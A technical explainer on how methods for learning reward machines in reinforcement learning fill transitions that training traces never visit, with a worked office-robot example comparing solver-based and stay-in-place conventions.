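# How learned reward machines handle events never seen in training

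## Reward machines and the transitions their training data leave empty

A reward machine is a finite-state machine that rewards a reinforcement-learning agent according to the order in which events happen. For example, it might give a reward of 1 for bringing coffee to an office and 0 for arriving without it. *Using Reward Machines for High-Level Task Specification and Decomposition in Reinforcement Learning* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea, with each machine written by hand. Later methods learn the machine from recorded episodes. These episodes contain only the sequences of events that happened to occur, but the machine needs a response to every event in every state. The missing responses may come from a rule the method's designer chose or from an accident of the search algorithm, and either can change what the agent learns to do.

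### Rewards that depend on history

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment, such as its position on a map, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number, the reward. Researchers usually model this as a Markov decision process, which consists of a set S of states, a set A of actions, the probabilities p(s′|s, a) of moving to state s′ after taking action a in state s, a reward function and a discount factor γ. The agent looks for a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, with the highest expected return. The return from step t is the discounted sum r(t) + γ·r(t+1) + γ²·r(t+2) and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 adds 1 to this sum if it comes at step t and 0.9 if it comes at step t+1.

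In the standard model, the reward depends only on the current state, the action and the next state, but many ordinary tasks do not fit this model. *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) gives an example on a grid of 12 by 9 squares. The agent starts at (4,6), steps left to the coffee machine at (3,6), steps back to (4,6), and goes down two squares to the office at (4,4), where it earns 1. If it had gone straight down to the office, it would have earned 0. The right action also depends on more than the agent's position, because the agent must go left the first time it is at (4,6) and down the second time.

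Reward machines handle this with a small memory of events. An event, or label, is what the agent's detectors report at one step. Given a set P of propositions such as "coffee" and "office", a labelling function L maps each step (s, a, s′) to the set of propositions true at that step. The set of all possible labels, including the empty one, is 2^P. *Joint Inference of Reward Machines and Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (Xu, Gavran and colleagues, 2019) defines a trace as the sequence of labels in one episode together with the sequence of rewards. On the path just described, the labels are { }, {coffee}, { }, { }, {office}, and the reward of 1 comes with the last label.

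### The machine and its cells

Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues (2020), in *Reward Machines*, define a simple reward machine as a tuple ⟨U, u0, F, δu, δr⟩, where:

- U is a finite set of machine states, each recording how far the task has got;
- u0 is the machine state in which every episode starts;
- F is a set of terminal states, separate from U, in which the episode is over;
- δu : U × 2^P → U ∪ F is the next-state function;
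- δr : U × 2^P → ℝ is the reward function.

At each step, the machine reads the label, outputs the reward that δr gives for its current state and that label, and moves to the state that δu gives. A pair of a machine state and a label is called a cell, as in a table with states as rows and labels as columns. Both functions have a value in every cell. Terminal states have no cells because the episode ends there.

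In their version of the coffee task, the building also contains decorations, which the agent breaks if it steps on them. The reward machine stays in u0 until the agent reaches the coffee machine, then moves to u1. Reaching the office from u1 leads to a terminal state with reward 1, and breaking a decoration in either state leads to a terminal state with reward 0. The 2018 version had no terminal states. There, a broken decoration sent the machine to an ordinary state that it could never leave and that always gave reward 0, so the agent receives the same reward in both versions.

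Definitions also differ over where the reward attaches. Parac and colleagues, like the 2018 paper, attach it to a pair of machine states, the one the machine leaves and the one it enters, instead of to a machine state and a label. This matters for empty cells because choosing a cell's next state may also determine its reward. If the machine gives a reward of 1 for moving from "has coffee" to "done", then under the state-pair definition it gives that reward whichever event causes the move.

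Someone designing a reward machine by hand usually writes a logical formula on each edge of a diagram instead of filling in the cells one by one. The office grid has eight propositions and therefore 256 labels, so a machine with two non-terminal states has 512 cells. An edge marked "neither coffee nor a decoration" covers 64 labels at once, and *Learning Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues, 2021) includes some edges marked "otherwise". The designer knows the task, so a catch-all edge records a decision about it, whereas a learning algorithm has only the traces.

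### The policy sees pairs of states

The reward depends on the past only through the machine state, so a pair (s, u) of environment state and machine state has everything the agent needs to predict its reward. Toro Icarte and colleagues define a combined Markov decision process whose states are these pairs. When the environment moves from s to s′ and the step has label σ, the pair moves from (s, u) to (s′, δu(u, σ)) and the agent earns δr(u, σ). The policy takes the form π(a|s, u). On the 12-by-9 grid, a machine with two non-terminal states turns 108 positions into 216 pairs, so the policy can go left at (4,6) in u0 and down at the same position in u1. Any policy earns the same expected return in the combined process as in the environment with the machine attached.

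The best achievable value of action a in the pair (s, u) then satisfies

Q(s, u, a) = Σ p(s′|s, a) · [ δr(u, σ) + γ · max Q(s′, u′, a′) ], with σ = L(s, a, s′) and u′ = δu(u, σ),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′ and the maximum over the next actions a′. Both functions of the machine sit inside the bracket. The value of a step depends on what the machine pays for it and also on which machine state comes next, because that state determines what the agent can still earn. Nothing else in the equation describes the task. So the completed machine is the objective, and this holds as much for a cell that somebody filled without evidence as for a cell that a hundred traces support. A policy can be optimal for the combined process and poor at the job.

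Learners that still receive the true reward have a partial check on how the learned machine fills transitions missing from its training data. In the algorithm of Xu and colleagues, the agent uses the observed reward for the step it took, but the learned machine supplies the next machine state. The same step also trains the policy for machine states the agent was not in, using rewards that come only from the machine.

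### Three traces and eight cells

A small example shows how the gaps arise. A robot works in an office building with detectors for coffee (c), the office (o), mail (m) and a plant (p). The true task gives a reward of 1 for getting coffee and then reaching the office. Mail is harmless. Once the robot touches the plant, it can no longer earn a reward.

Each square of the building holds at most one of these things, so only five of the 16 possible subsets of the four propositions can occur: the four single events and the empty label. The empty label's transitions do not have to be guessed. Wu, Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Inferring Reward Machines and Transition Machines from Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, remove inputs such as "no event", which they know in advance to change nothing, before learning starts, and afterwards add them back to every state as transitions from the state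 to itself. With 1,000 traces from a 25-by-25 grid, their full method took 412 seconds, and without this step it was still running after 172,800 seconds (two days). The robot's traces likewise leave out the steps on which nothing happened.

The training data consist of three traces:

- (c, o), with rewards 0, 1;
- (o, c, o), with rewards 0, 0, 1;
- (o, o), with rewards 0, 0.

Xu and colleagues define the learner's task as finding a machine with as few states as possible that reproduces the rewards of every trace. If (c, o) were the only trace, one non-terminal state would be enough, because coffee could leave the machine in the same state and the office could end the episode with a reward of 1. Adding (o, c, o) makes that impossible, because the office now gives a reward of 0 at the start of an episode and 1 after coffee. The machine needs a start state u0 and a second state u1, "has coffee",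 besides the terminal state "done".

These two traces still do not settle where (u0, o) leads. They also fit a machine with the same number of states in which (u0, o) leads to u1 and a coffee event in u1 leaves it in u1. On (c, o), this machine goes from u0 to u1 to done and gives rewards 0, 1. On (o, c, o), it goes from u0 to u1, stays in u1, then moves to done, and gives 0, 0, 1. It would also reward a robot for visiting the office twice without getting coffee. The trace (o, o) excludes this machine, because it would have given 1 on the second visit and the recorded reward is 0. The pair (u0, o) cannot lead to done either, because the episode continues after that event in two of the traces. It must therefore lead back to u0, which matches what a person would assume, that arriving without coffee changes nothing.

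Preprocessing the traces can affect which machines fit them. Parac and colleagues delete empty labels and then merge identical neighbouring labels. This shortens the traces but would turn (o, o) into (o), and a single office visit with reward 0 fits both machines. The robot's traces keep repeated labels.

State-merging algorithms, a common family of learners, also leave transitions empty. They start from a prefix tree, which has one node for every beginning of a recorded trace. For the robot it has seven nodes: the empty beginning, c, (c, o), o, (o, c), (o, c, o) and (o, o). In *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning*, a paper on a software library for learning automata, von Berg and Aichernig (2025) point out that such a tree describes exactly the observed traces. The algorithm then merges nodes as long as the merged machine does not contradict the data. Here the empty beginning, o and (o,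 o) can become u0, the nodes c and (o, c) can become u1, and the two nodes at which an episode ended in success can become done. Merged nodes share their transitions, but if none of them had a transition for some event, the merged state has none either.

The result is a partial machine, meaning one in which some cells are undefined:

| Machine state | coffee (c) | office (o) | mail (m) | plant (p) |
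|---|---|---|---|---|
| u0 (start) | to u1, reward 0 | to u0, reward 0 | empty | empty |
| u1 (has coffee) | empty | to done, reward 1 | empty | empty |

The traces pass through three of the eight cells. The other five are unobserved transitions: (u0, m) and (u0, p), mail and the plant before the robot has coffee; (u1, c), a second visit to the coffee machine; and (u1, m) and (u1, p), mail and the plant once it has coffee.

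### How many machines fit

Automata theory has long had a standard way to handle missing transitions. Straubing and Weil (2010), in *An Introduction to Finite Automata and their Connection to Logic*, call an automaton complete if every state has at least one transition for every letter of its alphabet. They complete a partial automaton by adding a new state, sending every missing transition to it, and having every letter lead from the new state back to itself. The completed automaton accepts the same words, because the automata in their chapter only accept or reject, and a run that reaches a missing transition could not have led to acceptance. In a learned reward machine, a missing transition means only that no episode in the sample took it, so the event might be harmless, fatal or worth a reward.

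If each of the five empty cells may lead to any of the existing states u0, u1 and done, there are 3^5 = 243 completions. Adding a failure state that has no way out and gives no reward raises this to 4^5 = 1,024. If each empty cell's reward can only be 0 or 1, there are 2^5 = 32 ways to assign the rewards, so the totals become 7,776 and 32,768. If rewards can be any real number, there are infinitely many completions. Some learners use a formula that determines the rewards of empty cells. Toro Icarte, Waldie and colleagues estimate a cell's reward by adding up the rewards observed there and dividing by the number of observations plus a small constant, so the estimate for a cell that no trace crosses is 0 divided by that constant, which is 0.

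All of these machines reproduce the three traces perfectly, because they differ only in cells the traces never enter. The 243 completions also have the same number of states, so preferring smaller machines does not help to choose among them. If all five rewards are 0, only one of the 243 gives the same reward as the true task on every sequence of events. In that machine, mail changes nothing in either state, a second coffee changes nothing, and the plant leads to done, which ends the episode with no reward. If the failure state is also available, four machines match the true task, because each of the two plant cells can lead to either failure or done.

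More data would shrink the problem, and enough would remove it. Wu and colleagues prove that their algorithm returns the smallest correct machine when the sample is "structure complete", meaning that the traces visit every machine state, cross every transition, and contain evidence that tells any two different states apart. They add that this condition is sufficient but not necessary, and that in practice the algorithm needs only enough evidence to prevent wrong merges. That much evidence can identify the states and still leave a cell empty. The robot's three traces, for example, identify u0 and u1 beyond doubt among machines of that size but contain no plant.

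Some empty cells can hold anything without causing harm. Xu and colleagues call a label sequence attainable if the environment can produce it with positive probability, and they note that several machines may encode the same reward function, agreeing on the attainable sequences and differing on the rest. In one of their experiments, with a simulated car that must obey right-of-way rules, the learned machine differed from the true one but was equivalent to it on every attainable sequence. If the robot's building had no plant, the cells (u0, p) and (u1, p) could hold anything. But the building has a plant and a mail room, and the robot can go back for a second coffee, so all five cells are within reach.

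### The map and the three conventions

Three routes lead from the coffee machine to the office. The shortest takes 4 steps and goes through the plant. Another takes 6 steps and goes through the mail room, with the mail event on step 3. The third takes 8 steps and passes neither the plant nor the mail room. If the reward machine gives a reward of 1 on the last step, a route of n steps has a discounted return of 0.9^(n−1) when the robot leaves the coffee machine.

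| Route | Steps | Events after coffee | Value if the machine pays | Value in the true task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the plant | 4 | p, o | 0.729 | 0 |
| Through the mail room | 6 | m, o | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| Clear | 8 | o | 0.478 | 0.478 |

A robot that understood the task would walk through the mail room. The value of the clear route depends only on the cell (u1, o), which the traces fill, so it is 0.478 under all 1,024 completions. The value of the other two routes to the trained policy depends on (u1, p) and (u1, m), which the traces leave empty.

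A completion convention is a rule that fills all the undefined cells of a partial machine in the same way. Three are common enough to have names:

- Stay in place, or self-loop: an unseen event leaves the machine state unchanged.
- Rejecting sink: an unseen event moves the machine to a failure state that it cannot leave.
- Reset: an unseen event returns the machine to its initial state, u0.

In the robot's machine, each convention sets the reward in the five cells to 0 and yields exactly one of the 1,024 completions.

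## Cells filled by the learner's own search

Two early learning methods, one by Xu and colleagues and the other by Toro Icarte and colleagues in *Learning Reward Machines*, use none of the three conventions. Both require a next state in every cell and use a general-purpose search program to choose it. A cell that no trace crosses then holds whatever value the search ends on.

### The formula behind JIRP

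Xu and colleagues' method, JIRP (joint inference of reward machines and policies), uses a SAT solver, a program that either finds true-or-false values satisfying a logical formula or reports that none exist. For k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, JIRP builds a formula that has a solution exactly when some machine with k states reproduces every trace in the sample, so the first solution gives a machine of the smallest possible size. Deciding whether such a machine exists with at most k states is NP-complete, and for larger samples Xu and colleagues switch to a state-merging heuristic, RPNI-RM, which sends missing transitions to a sink.

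The clauses of such a formula show what happens to an empty cell. Meshkat Alsadat, Gaglione and colleagues (2024), in *Using Large Language Models to Automate and Expedite Reinforcement Learning*, print them in full for a later learner that uses the same approach. The variables are:

- d(p, ℓ, q), true if label ℓ moves the machine from state p to state q;
- o(p, ℓ, r), true if the machine gives reward r in cell (p, ℓ), where r comes from a finite set of rewards;
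- x(λ, p), true if the machine is in state p after reading λ, the beginning of a recorded trace.

One group of clauses covers every state p and every label ℓ in 2^P. For each cell, it requires exactly one true d(p, ℓ, q) and exactly one true o(p, ℓ, r), so every cell has one next state and one reward. The other group ties the machine to the data. It places the machine in its start state before the first label, and wherever a recorded trace continues from λ with label ℓ and reward r, it adds

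x(λ, p) ∧ d(p, ℓ, q) → x(λℓ, q) and x(λ, p) → o(p, ℓ, r).

These implications constrain only the cells that a trace passes through. An unobserved cell must still have a next state and a reward, but no clause restricts which ones.

For the robot, k counts the non-terminal states, and "done" is one further destination. (Xu and colleagues' definition has no terminal states.) With k = 1 the formula has no solution, because one state cannot assign the office a reward of 0 before coffee and 1 after it. With k = 2 its solutions are the 7,776 completions counted earlier, so minimising the number of states determines k but does not determine how to fill the five empty cells.

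Learning an ordinary automaton can also leave several candidates of minimal size. *Symmetry Breaking Predicates for SAT-based DFA Identification* (Ulyantsev, Zakirzyanov and Shalyto, 2016) proposes a method that finds all automata of the desired size. It also adds clauses that fix the order in which the solver numbers the states, which reduces the number of copies that differ only in state names. Any two of the robot's 7,776 machines give different rewards on some sequence of events, so removing renamed copies would leave all of them.

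### Solver runs that disagree on the plant

JIRP takes one solution and trains a policy on it. The solution it gets depends on details such as the order of the variables or the random seed. The table shows three possible runs. In all three, the five free cells give reward 0, and the three cells not shown leave the state unchanged.

| Run | Plant after coffee (u1, p) | Mail after coffee (u1, m) | Route of the best policy | Value under the machine | Value in the true task |
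|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | stays in u1 | stays in u1 | through the plant | 0.729 | 0 |
| B | to done | stays in u1 | through the mail room | 0.590 | 0.590 |
| C | to done | to u0 | clear | 0.478 | 0.478 |

Only run B yields the route that a robot with the true machine would take. Run C is safe but wasteful, because the robot avoids a harmless mail room. Results can be worse when the search is free to choose the rewards. If a run sets the reward of (u1, p) to 1 and the next state to u1, a policy trained on the machine alone would step on and off the plant until the episode ended. With one contact every second step, the contacts are worth up to 1 + 0.81 + 0.81² + … ≈ 5.26, counted from the first one, compared with at most 0.729 for a delivery.

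Outside knowledge can be added to the formula as clauses. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues use a language model, GPT-3.5-Turbo, to write an automaton that accepts the label sequences it predicts will earn a positive reward. They then add clauses that prevent the reward machine from giving a positive reward on any sequence the automaton rejects. Because these clauses cover all labels, they also restrict cells that no trace uses. An automaton that rejects every sequence containing a plant would rule out the machine from run A, which gives a reward for (c, p, o). The learner discards advice that contradicts a recorded trace, but wrong advice about an event absent from the traces would pass this check.

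### Prediction sets in LRM

Toro Icarte and colleagues designed their method, LRM, for environments in which the agent sees only part of the state. In one of their test domains, pressing a button makes a cookie appear in one of two rooms, and the agent sees only the room it is in. A machine with a single state can predict every reward by giving 1 whenever the agent eats a cookie, but it would not help the agent remember where the cookie is. LRM therefore looks for a machine, with at most u_max states, whose state helps to predict the next label, rather than for the smallest machine that reproduces the rewards.

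The prediction set N(u, σ) contains every label that came directly after label σ in the traces while the machine was in state u. With x(i, t) for the machine state and σ(i, t) for the label at step t of trace i, the objective is to minimise

Σ log |N(x(i, t), σ(i, t))|

over all traces i and all steps t that have a successor. A step adds log 1 = 0 if only one label ever followed, and log 2 ≈ 0.69 if two did. In the cookie domain, a machine that tracks where the cookie is gets smaller sets, because it rules out a cookie in the other room.

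The robot's traces are too few to distinguish between machines using this objective. Suppose each episode begins with an empty label. Coffee or the office can follow either the empty label or a first office visit without coffee, but only the office follows coffee. The start of each of the three episodes adds log 2, and so does the first office visit in (o, c, o) and in (o, o), for a total of 5 log 2 ≈ 3.47. Every machine gets this score because the prediction sets here depend only on the label, so even the cell (u0, c), which the rewards settle in JIRP, is open. In practice, LRM starts from far more data. For example, Toro Icarte and colleagues' agent first takes 200,000 random steps. More data separates machines that sort the recorded steps differently, but a cell that no trace crosses adds nothing to the sum, however many traces there are.

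### Seen events, unseen events and random starts

One of their ways of solving the problem is a mixed integer linear program, an optimisation over whole and fractional numbers with linear constraints. A variable d(u, σ, u′) is 1 if label σ leads from u to u′ and 0 otherwise, and one constraint reads

Σ d(u, σ, u′) = 1 for every u in U and every σ in Σ,

where the sum runs over the next states u′ and Σ contains only the labels that occur in the traces. Another constraint forces a particular d(u, σ, u′) to be 1 when a trace makes that move.

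The robot's empty cells now fall into two groups. Coffee occurs in the traces, so the program must give (u1, c) exactly one successor, but the data do not affect which state it chooses. (An optional constraint for compressed traces would make the machine stay in u1.) Mail and the plant occur in no trace, so they are not in Σ, and the program has no variable for them in any state. The definition of a reward machine still requires a next state for both, so the software that runs the machine has to supply a default. This default can matter even for a learner that detects unexpected labels. In the training loop of Toro Icarte and colleagues, the agent computes the next machine state before checking whether the label was in the prediction set, a check that can trigger relearning.

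Their local search reaches the same kind of result by chance. It starts from a random machine, with every machine of at most u_max states equally likely. At each round it scores every machine that can be made by adding, removing or changing one transition, and moves to the one with the lowest score. When none scores lower than the current machine, it restarts from another random machine, and at the end it returns the best machine found. Changing a cell that no trace crosses leaves the score the same, and the search accepts only strict improvements. The cell therefore keeps the value it had in the random starting machine unless some other change routes a trace through it.

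Better optimisation does not help with these cells, because two machines that differ only in unvisited cells have equal scores. Toro Icarte and colleagues compared four solution methods on 120 problem instances and ran the two local-search methods five times on each instance, since different runs can end in different machines. Local search with restarts had the lowest average score and found the best solution in 85 instances, but these results do not show which of two equally scored machines is right about the unvisited cells.

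### An estimated reward of zero

The LRM objective does not involve rewards. After the search, Toro Icarte and colleagues fill them in with the averaging formula described earlier, which adds a small constant ε to the number of visits. In the robot's two-state machine with ε = 0.01, the traces visit (u1, o) twice, with reward 1 each time, so the estimate is 2/2.01 ≈ 0.995. They visit (u0, o) three times without reward, which gives 0/3.01 = 0. They never visit (u1, p), which gives 0/0.01 = 0, the same estimate as for a pair visited without reward.

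This rules out the robot that collects rewards from the plant itself, but not run A, because the next state of (u1, p) is still arbitrary. If the plant leaves the machine in u1, the robot gets 0 at the plant and almost 1 at the office at most three steps later, so the route through the plant remains the most valuable.

Zero is also not neutral in every task. In another test domain, the agent gets +1 for reaching the right symbol and −1 for reaching a wrong one, so an untried cell estimated at 0 looks better than a mistake the agent has already made. The agent can avoid the estimates by learning from the environment's own rewards, but it needs them when it uses one real step to train the policies of several machine states.

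### When an arbitrary choice does no harm

JIRP can later correct an arbitrarily filled cell because the agent keeps receiving the true reward. After each episode, JIRP compares the rewards received with those the machine predicts. If they differ, JIRP adds the episode to the sample as a counterexample and solves for a new machine.

Suppose run A sends the robot through the plant to the office. The machine predicts the rewards 0, 0, 1, but the robot receives 0, 0, 0. Once (c, p, o) is in the sample, (u1, p) can no longer lead to u1, where the office gives 1, or to done, because the episode continued. In a machine with two non-terminal states, that leaves only u0. The smallest machine that fits therefore treats the plant as making the robot lose its coffee, and it would still give a reward for delivering a second coffee afterwards. That is wrong, but a policy trained on it may well avoid the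 plant. A further trace, (c, p, c, o) with no reward, excludes this machine too. No solution with k = 2 remains, and at k = 3 a failure state becomes possible. The new state adds four cells, and no trace uses the ones for mail and the plant.

JIRP stores only counterexamples, so the sample also omits episodes whose rewards matched the predictions, and those episodes add nothing to the formula. Even if the robot has walked through the mail room a hundred times and received the predicted reward each time, the next solver run can still change (u1, m).

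Xu and colleagues prove that this process nevertheless ends well. Let |M| be the number of environment states and |A| the number of states in the true machine. If episodes last at least

2^(|M|+1) · (|A| + 1) − 1

steps, then as the number of episodes goes to infinity, JIRP learns, with probability 1, a machine that gives the same rewards as the true one on all attainable sequences. Its policy also converges to an optimal one. The proof uses minimality to show that the machine eventually stops changing. The true machine fits every sample, so no learned machine is ever larger than it, and a machine that a counterexample has refuted never comes back. Only finitely many candidates of that size exist. If the final one still differed from the true machine on some attainable sequence, it would also differ on one short enough to fit in an episode. The agent explores with random actions, so it would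 eventually produce that sequence, which would be a new counterexample.

For 108 grid positions and a machine with three states, the bound is about 2.6 × 10^33 steps, while Xu and colleagues used episodes of 1,000 steps in their office grid of that size. The bound is exponential because their proof tracks the set of positions the agent could be in after a given label sequence. Meshkat Alsadat and colleagues give a polynomial bound for their method, which comes to 2,592 steps for the same sizes and a three-state advice automaton. Their proof assumes that every label sequence is attainable.

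Neither bound limits the number of episodes. If the learner touches the plant after coffee in one episode out of 10,000 on average, the chance that 10,000 episodes all miss it is about 37%. A wrong value in (u1, p) goes uncorrected until the learner does so.

LRM has a weaker guarantee. If a machine with at most u_max states captures everything relevant about the past, it will be among the best-scoring machines given unlimited data from a policy that keeps trying every action, but other machines can score equally well. Toro Icarte and colleagues describe an environment in which a force pulls the agent down and a button switches the force off. Pressing the button changes how likely the next labels are but not which labels are possible, so remembering the press may not improve a machine's score.

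### Impossible events and untried ones

A cell can be empty because the environment never produces the event in that machine state, so its value has no effect. It can also be empty because the agent has not yet encountered the event there, and then its value matters as soon as a policy reaches it. Distinguishing these cases requires knowledge beyond the traces, such as a map of the building or a model of the environment.

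Whether a cell is impossible or merely untried also depends on the environment, because different environments have different attainable sequences. If the robot learns its machine in a building with no plant, every filling of (u0, p) and (u1, p) satisfies the guarantee, and training there can never produce a counterexample. If the machine is then moved to a second building, where the shortest route from the coffee machine runs through a plant, the two cells become possible but untried. The solver set their values when those values made no difference. If (u1, p) leads to u1, the robot takes the plant route, expects 0.729 and earns 0. If it no longer receives the true reward after the move, nothing in its experience contradicts the machine.

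Smaller changes, such as an unlocked door or a new starting position, can also make new sequences attainable without adding a new kind of event. The learned machine for the simulated car matched the true one only on attainable sequences, so the proof of equivalence applies only to the road map on which Xu and colleagues trained it.

### Machines that one environment cannot tell apart

Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025), in *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, build this limit into their definition of success. Their learner observes how an expert acts in each environment state after each possible sequence of labels, but not the rewards or machine states. They name partial reachability, meaning that a given environment may not trigger every transition of the machine, as one of the two main difficulties. They call two machines policy-equivalent with respect to a labelled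 environment if the optimal policies for both produce the same behaviour after every sequence the environment allows. The learner succeeds if it recovers any machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one.

The SAT formula of Shehab and colleagues also requires exactly one next state for every machine state and label. If, in the data, the expert acts differently in the same environment state after two label sequences, the formula requires those sequences to lead to different machine states. Shehab and colleagues prove that sequences of length |S|·u_max² are enough to find a policy-equivalent machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and u_max is an upper bound on the number of machine states. Any longer sequence must repeat a combination of environment state, true machine state and learned machine state, so the loop between the repeats can be cut out. For 108 positions and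 three machine states, the length is 972.

What a learner can recover depends on the environment and the task. In one example, where the task was to patrol four rooms in order, the formula had exactly six solutions, all of them the true machine with its states renamed. Placing a hallway between the rooms lengthened the shortest label sequence that reaches the machine's last state from three labels to five, so the learner needed longer observations.

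In a block-stacking task, the expert's behaviour was consistent with more than one reward machine. The robot had to build configuration a and then b without passing through a forbidden configuration d. Success gave a reward of 1 at every later step, while passing through d gave 0.2 once and then 0 forever. The expert has no reason to prefer any action in either final state, so it acts at random after both success and failure. With up to four machine states allowed, the formula had more than 1,000 solutions. With three, it had only one, apart from renaming the states. That solution most likely merges success and failure into a single state. If so, preferring the smallest machine would remove the ambiguity by discarding the difference between a correct stack and a forbidden one.

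The later paper *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay, 2026) drops the assumption that the labels are known and lets the learner request extensions of trajectories. These requests could fill an untried cell but not an impossible one, because no trajectory in the environment passes through it.

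## Staying in place on an unseen event

Instead of leaving the choice to the search, a designer can decide in advance that the machine stays in its current state when nothing in the learned machine covers an event. One family of learners does this using inductive logic programming, which looks for a short set of logical rules consistent with examples. *Induction and Exploitation of Subgoal Automata for Reinforcement Learning* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2020) presents one such learner, ISA. Parac and colleagues build on it in Prob-IRM, which also copes with detectors that make mistakes.

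### Formulas on edges and the default loop

ISA learns a subgoal automaton, which is closely related to a reward machine. The automaton has a start state u0, an accepting state for success and a rejecting state for failure, and it never leaves the accepting or rejecting state. The agent gets a reward of 1 when the automaton enters the accepting state and 0 otherwise. For the robot, the accepting state is "done".

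Each edge leads from one state to a different one and carries a logical formula over the events, such as "coffee and not office". Events in the current label count as true and all others as false. The next state is then:

- δ(u, σ) = u′ if the label σ satisfies the formula on an edge from u to u′;
- δ(u, σ) = u if σ satisfies no formula on any edge out of u.

The second line is the stay-in-place convention. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues write the automaton as a logic program, where this line becomes a rule that the automaton stays in state X at step T if the program cannot derive that an outgoing edge of X applies at T. The learner can only choose edges between different states, so all loops come from this rule. In the finished machine, a loop that a hundred traces support therefore looks the same as a loop that no trace supports, because both are represented by missing edges.

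A few formulas settle a large number of cells. For the coffee task on the office grid, the automaton has these five edges:

- from u0, "coffee and not office" leads to u1, "coffee and office" to the accepting state, and "decoration and not coffee" to the rejecting state;
- from u1, "office" leads to the accepting state, and "decoration and not office" to the rejecting state.

The five formulas cover 384 of the 512 cells, and the default fills the other 128.

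An unobserved cell does not always get a loop, because a formula learned from other labels may already cover it. If a decoration and the coffee machine shared a square, the label would satisfy "coffee and not office", and the automaton would move to u1 despite the broken decoration. Parac and colleagues draw a reward machine for the same task in which any label containing a decoration leads to the rejecting state. The two machines differ only when a decoration shares a square with coffee or the office.

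### Why short rule sets leave events out

ISA passes its traces to ILASP, an inductive logic programming system that returns a smallest set of rules consistent with all of them. Each edge adds one rule, and so does each event that the edge's formula requires or excludes. ILASP leaves out an edge for an event that makes no difference to any trace, because the edge would add rules without helping to fit the traces.

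What the rules have to explain depends on how each episode ended. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues distinguish three kinds of trace:

- a goal trace comes from an episode that ended in success, and the automaton must finish it in the accepting state;
- a dead-end trace comes from an episode that ended without success, and the automaton must finish it in the rejecting state;
- an incomplete trace stops while the episode is still open, and the automaton must finish it in neither.

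The robot's traces (c, o) and (o, c, o) are goal traces, and (o, o) is incomplete if the robot ran out of time. These three traces alone allow an automaton that is too simple, with a single edge from u0 to "done" that requires coffee. The automaton never leaves "done", so it finishes both goal traces there, and it finishes (o, o) in u0. It would reward the robot for picking up coffee without delivering it.

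The incomplete trace (c) rules out this automaton because the episode had not ended when the robot picked up the coffee. ISA would collect this trace the first time the robot picked up coffee and the automaton reached "done" too early. To prevent overgeneralisation, Parac and colleagues add such traces without waiting for a mistake, using the beginnings of goal and dead-end traces as incomplete examples.

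Empty steps, on which nothing happens, can also matter, because ILASP may learn an edge with no formula, which the automaton takes on any label. If the data contain no empty steps, only the office ever follows coffee, and the edge from u1 to "done" needs no formula. An automaton with that edge would give the robot a reward of 1 for touching the plant. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues define traces to include empty steps, and one such step after the coffee is enough to exclude the edge. Any other event that follows coffee without ending the episode also excludes it.

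With the empty steps and the shortened traces included, the smallest rule set for the robot has four rules. Two define an edge from u0 to u1 that requires coffee, and the other two define an edge from u1 to "done" that requires the office. No rule involves mail or the plant, so neither event changes the machine's state.

### The robot takes the plant route

The default now determines all five empty cells:

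| Cell | Staying in place | True task |
|---|---|---|
| Mail before coffee (u0, m) | stays in u0 | no effect |
| Plant before coffee (u0, p) | stays in u0 | no reward possible afterwards |
| Second coffee (u1, c) | stays in u1 | no effect |
| Mail after coffee (u1, m) | stays in u1 | no effect |
| Plant after coffee (u1, p) | stays in u1 | no reward possible afterwards |

The two mail cells and the second coffee cell are correct. A robot with this machine can walk through the mail room without affecting its progress, and it keeps credit for its coffee if it passes the coffee machine again. But the plant cells are wrong. This is the machine from solver run A, so the best policy under it again takes the plant route, which has a value of 0.729 under the machine but earns 0 in the true task.

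An event that appears on no edge out of a state has no effect in that state. The solver might have returned a different machine, but this learner produces the same one every time, so a person who knows this rule can predict the mistake from the events on the edges.

The convention is right for most cells because most events are irrelevant to most tasks. The office-grid automaton has 16 cells in which exactly one event occurs. Coffee advances the task in u0, and the office advances it in u1. If the traces had shown only those two moves, the convention would be right for 12 of the other 14 cells. The two errors would be on decorations, one in each state.

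The number of wrong cells understates the damage, though. The robot's machine has three of its five empty cells right, and the robot still earns nothing. A prohibition is often worth stating because the forbidden action would otherwise be useful. The plant route, for example, is useful because it is short. Training a policy on the machine then favors entering the cells that the convention gets wrong.

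An unseen event can also be a new way of making progress. If the building had a second source of coffee with its own event, and no trace contained that event, the machine would stay in u0 when the robot collected coffee there. This mistake is milder, because the robot keeps using the old source and loses at most the time the new one would have saved.

### How these learners acquire a rejecting state

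ILASP can draw an edge into the rejecting state only if that state is available, and Furelos-Blanco and colleagues leave it out to save time when the data contain no dead-end trace. For the robot, with two non-terminal states, four events and at most one edge between any two states, this cuts the number of rules available to ILASP from 54 to 36. Even if the state were available, the smallest rule set would not use it, since it isn't needed to explain any trace.

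Suppose first that touching the plant ended the episode, as breaking a decoration does on the office grid. One episode in which the robot picked up coffee and then hit the plant would give the dead-end trace (c, p). The smallest rule set would then have three more rules. Two would add an edge from u1 to the rejecting state, with the plant as its condition. The third would keep the machine deterministic, since edges from one state to different states must have mutually exclusive formulas. It would make either the office edge require no plant or the plant edge require no office.

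This trace corrects (u1, p) but not (u0, p). The robot would avoid the plant while carrying coffee, but it could still walk through it on the way to the coffee machine. A rule such as "never touch the plant" applies in every machine state, but the learner has to represent it as a separate edge in each state and needs a dead-end trace for each edge.

In the robot's actual building, the episode continues after the plant, and the robot can walk on to the office, where it receives nothing. This makes (c, p, o) an incomplete trace, so the automaton must not finish it in the rejecting state. ISA would find this trace during training, because the automaton would be in "done" while the episode was still open, and would then learn a new automaton. As in JIRP, the new automaton first returns to u0 at the plant, and a later counterexample forces the learner to add an ordinary state.

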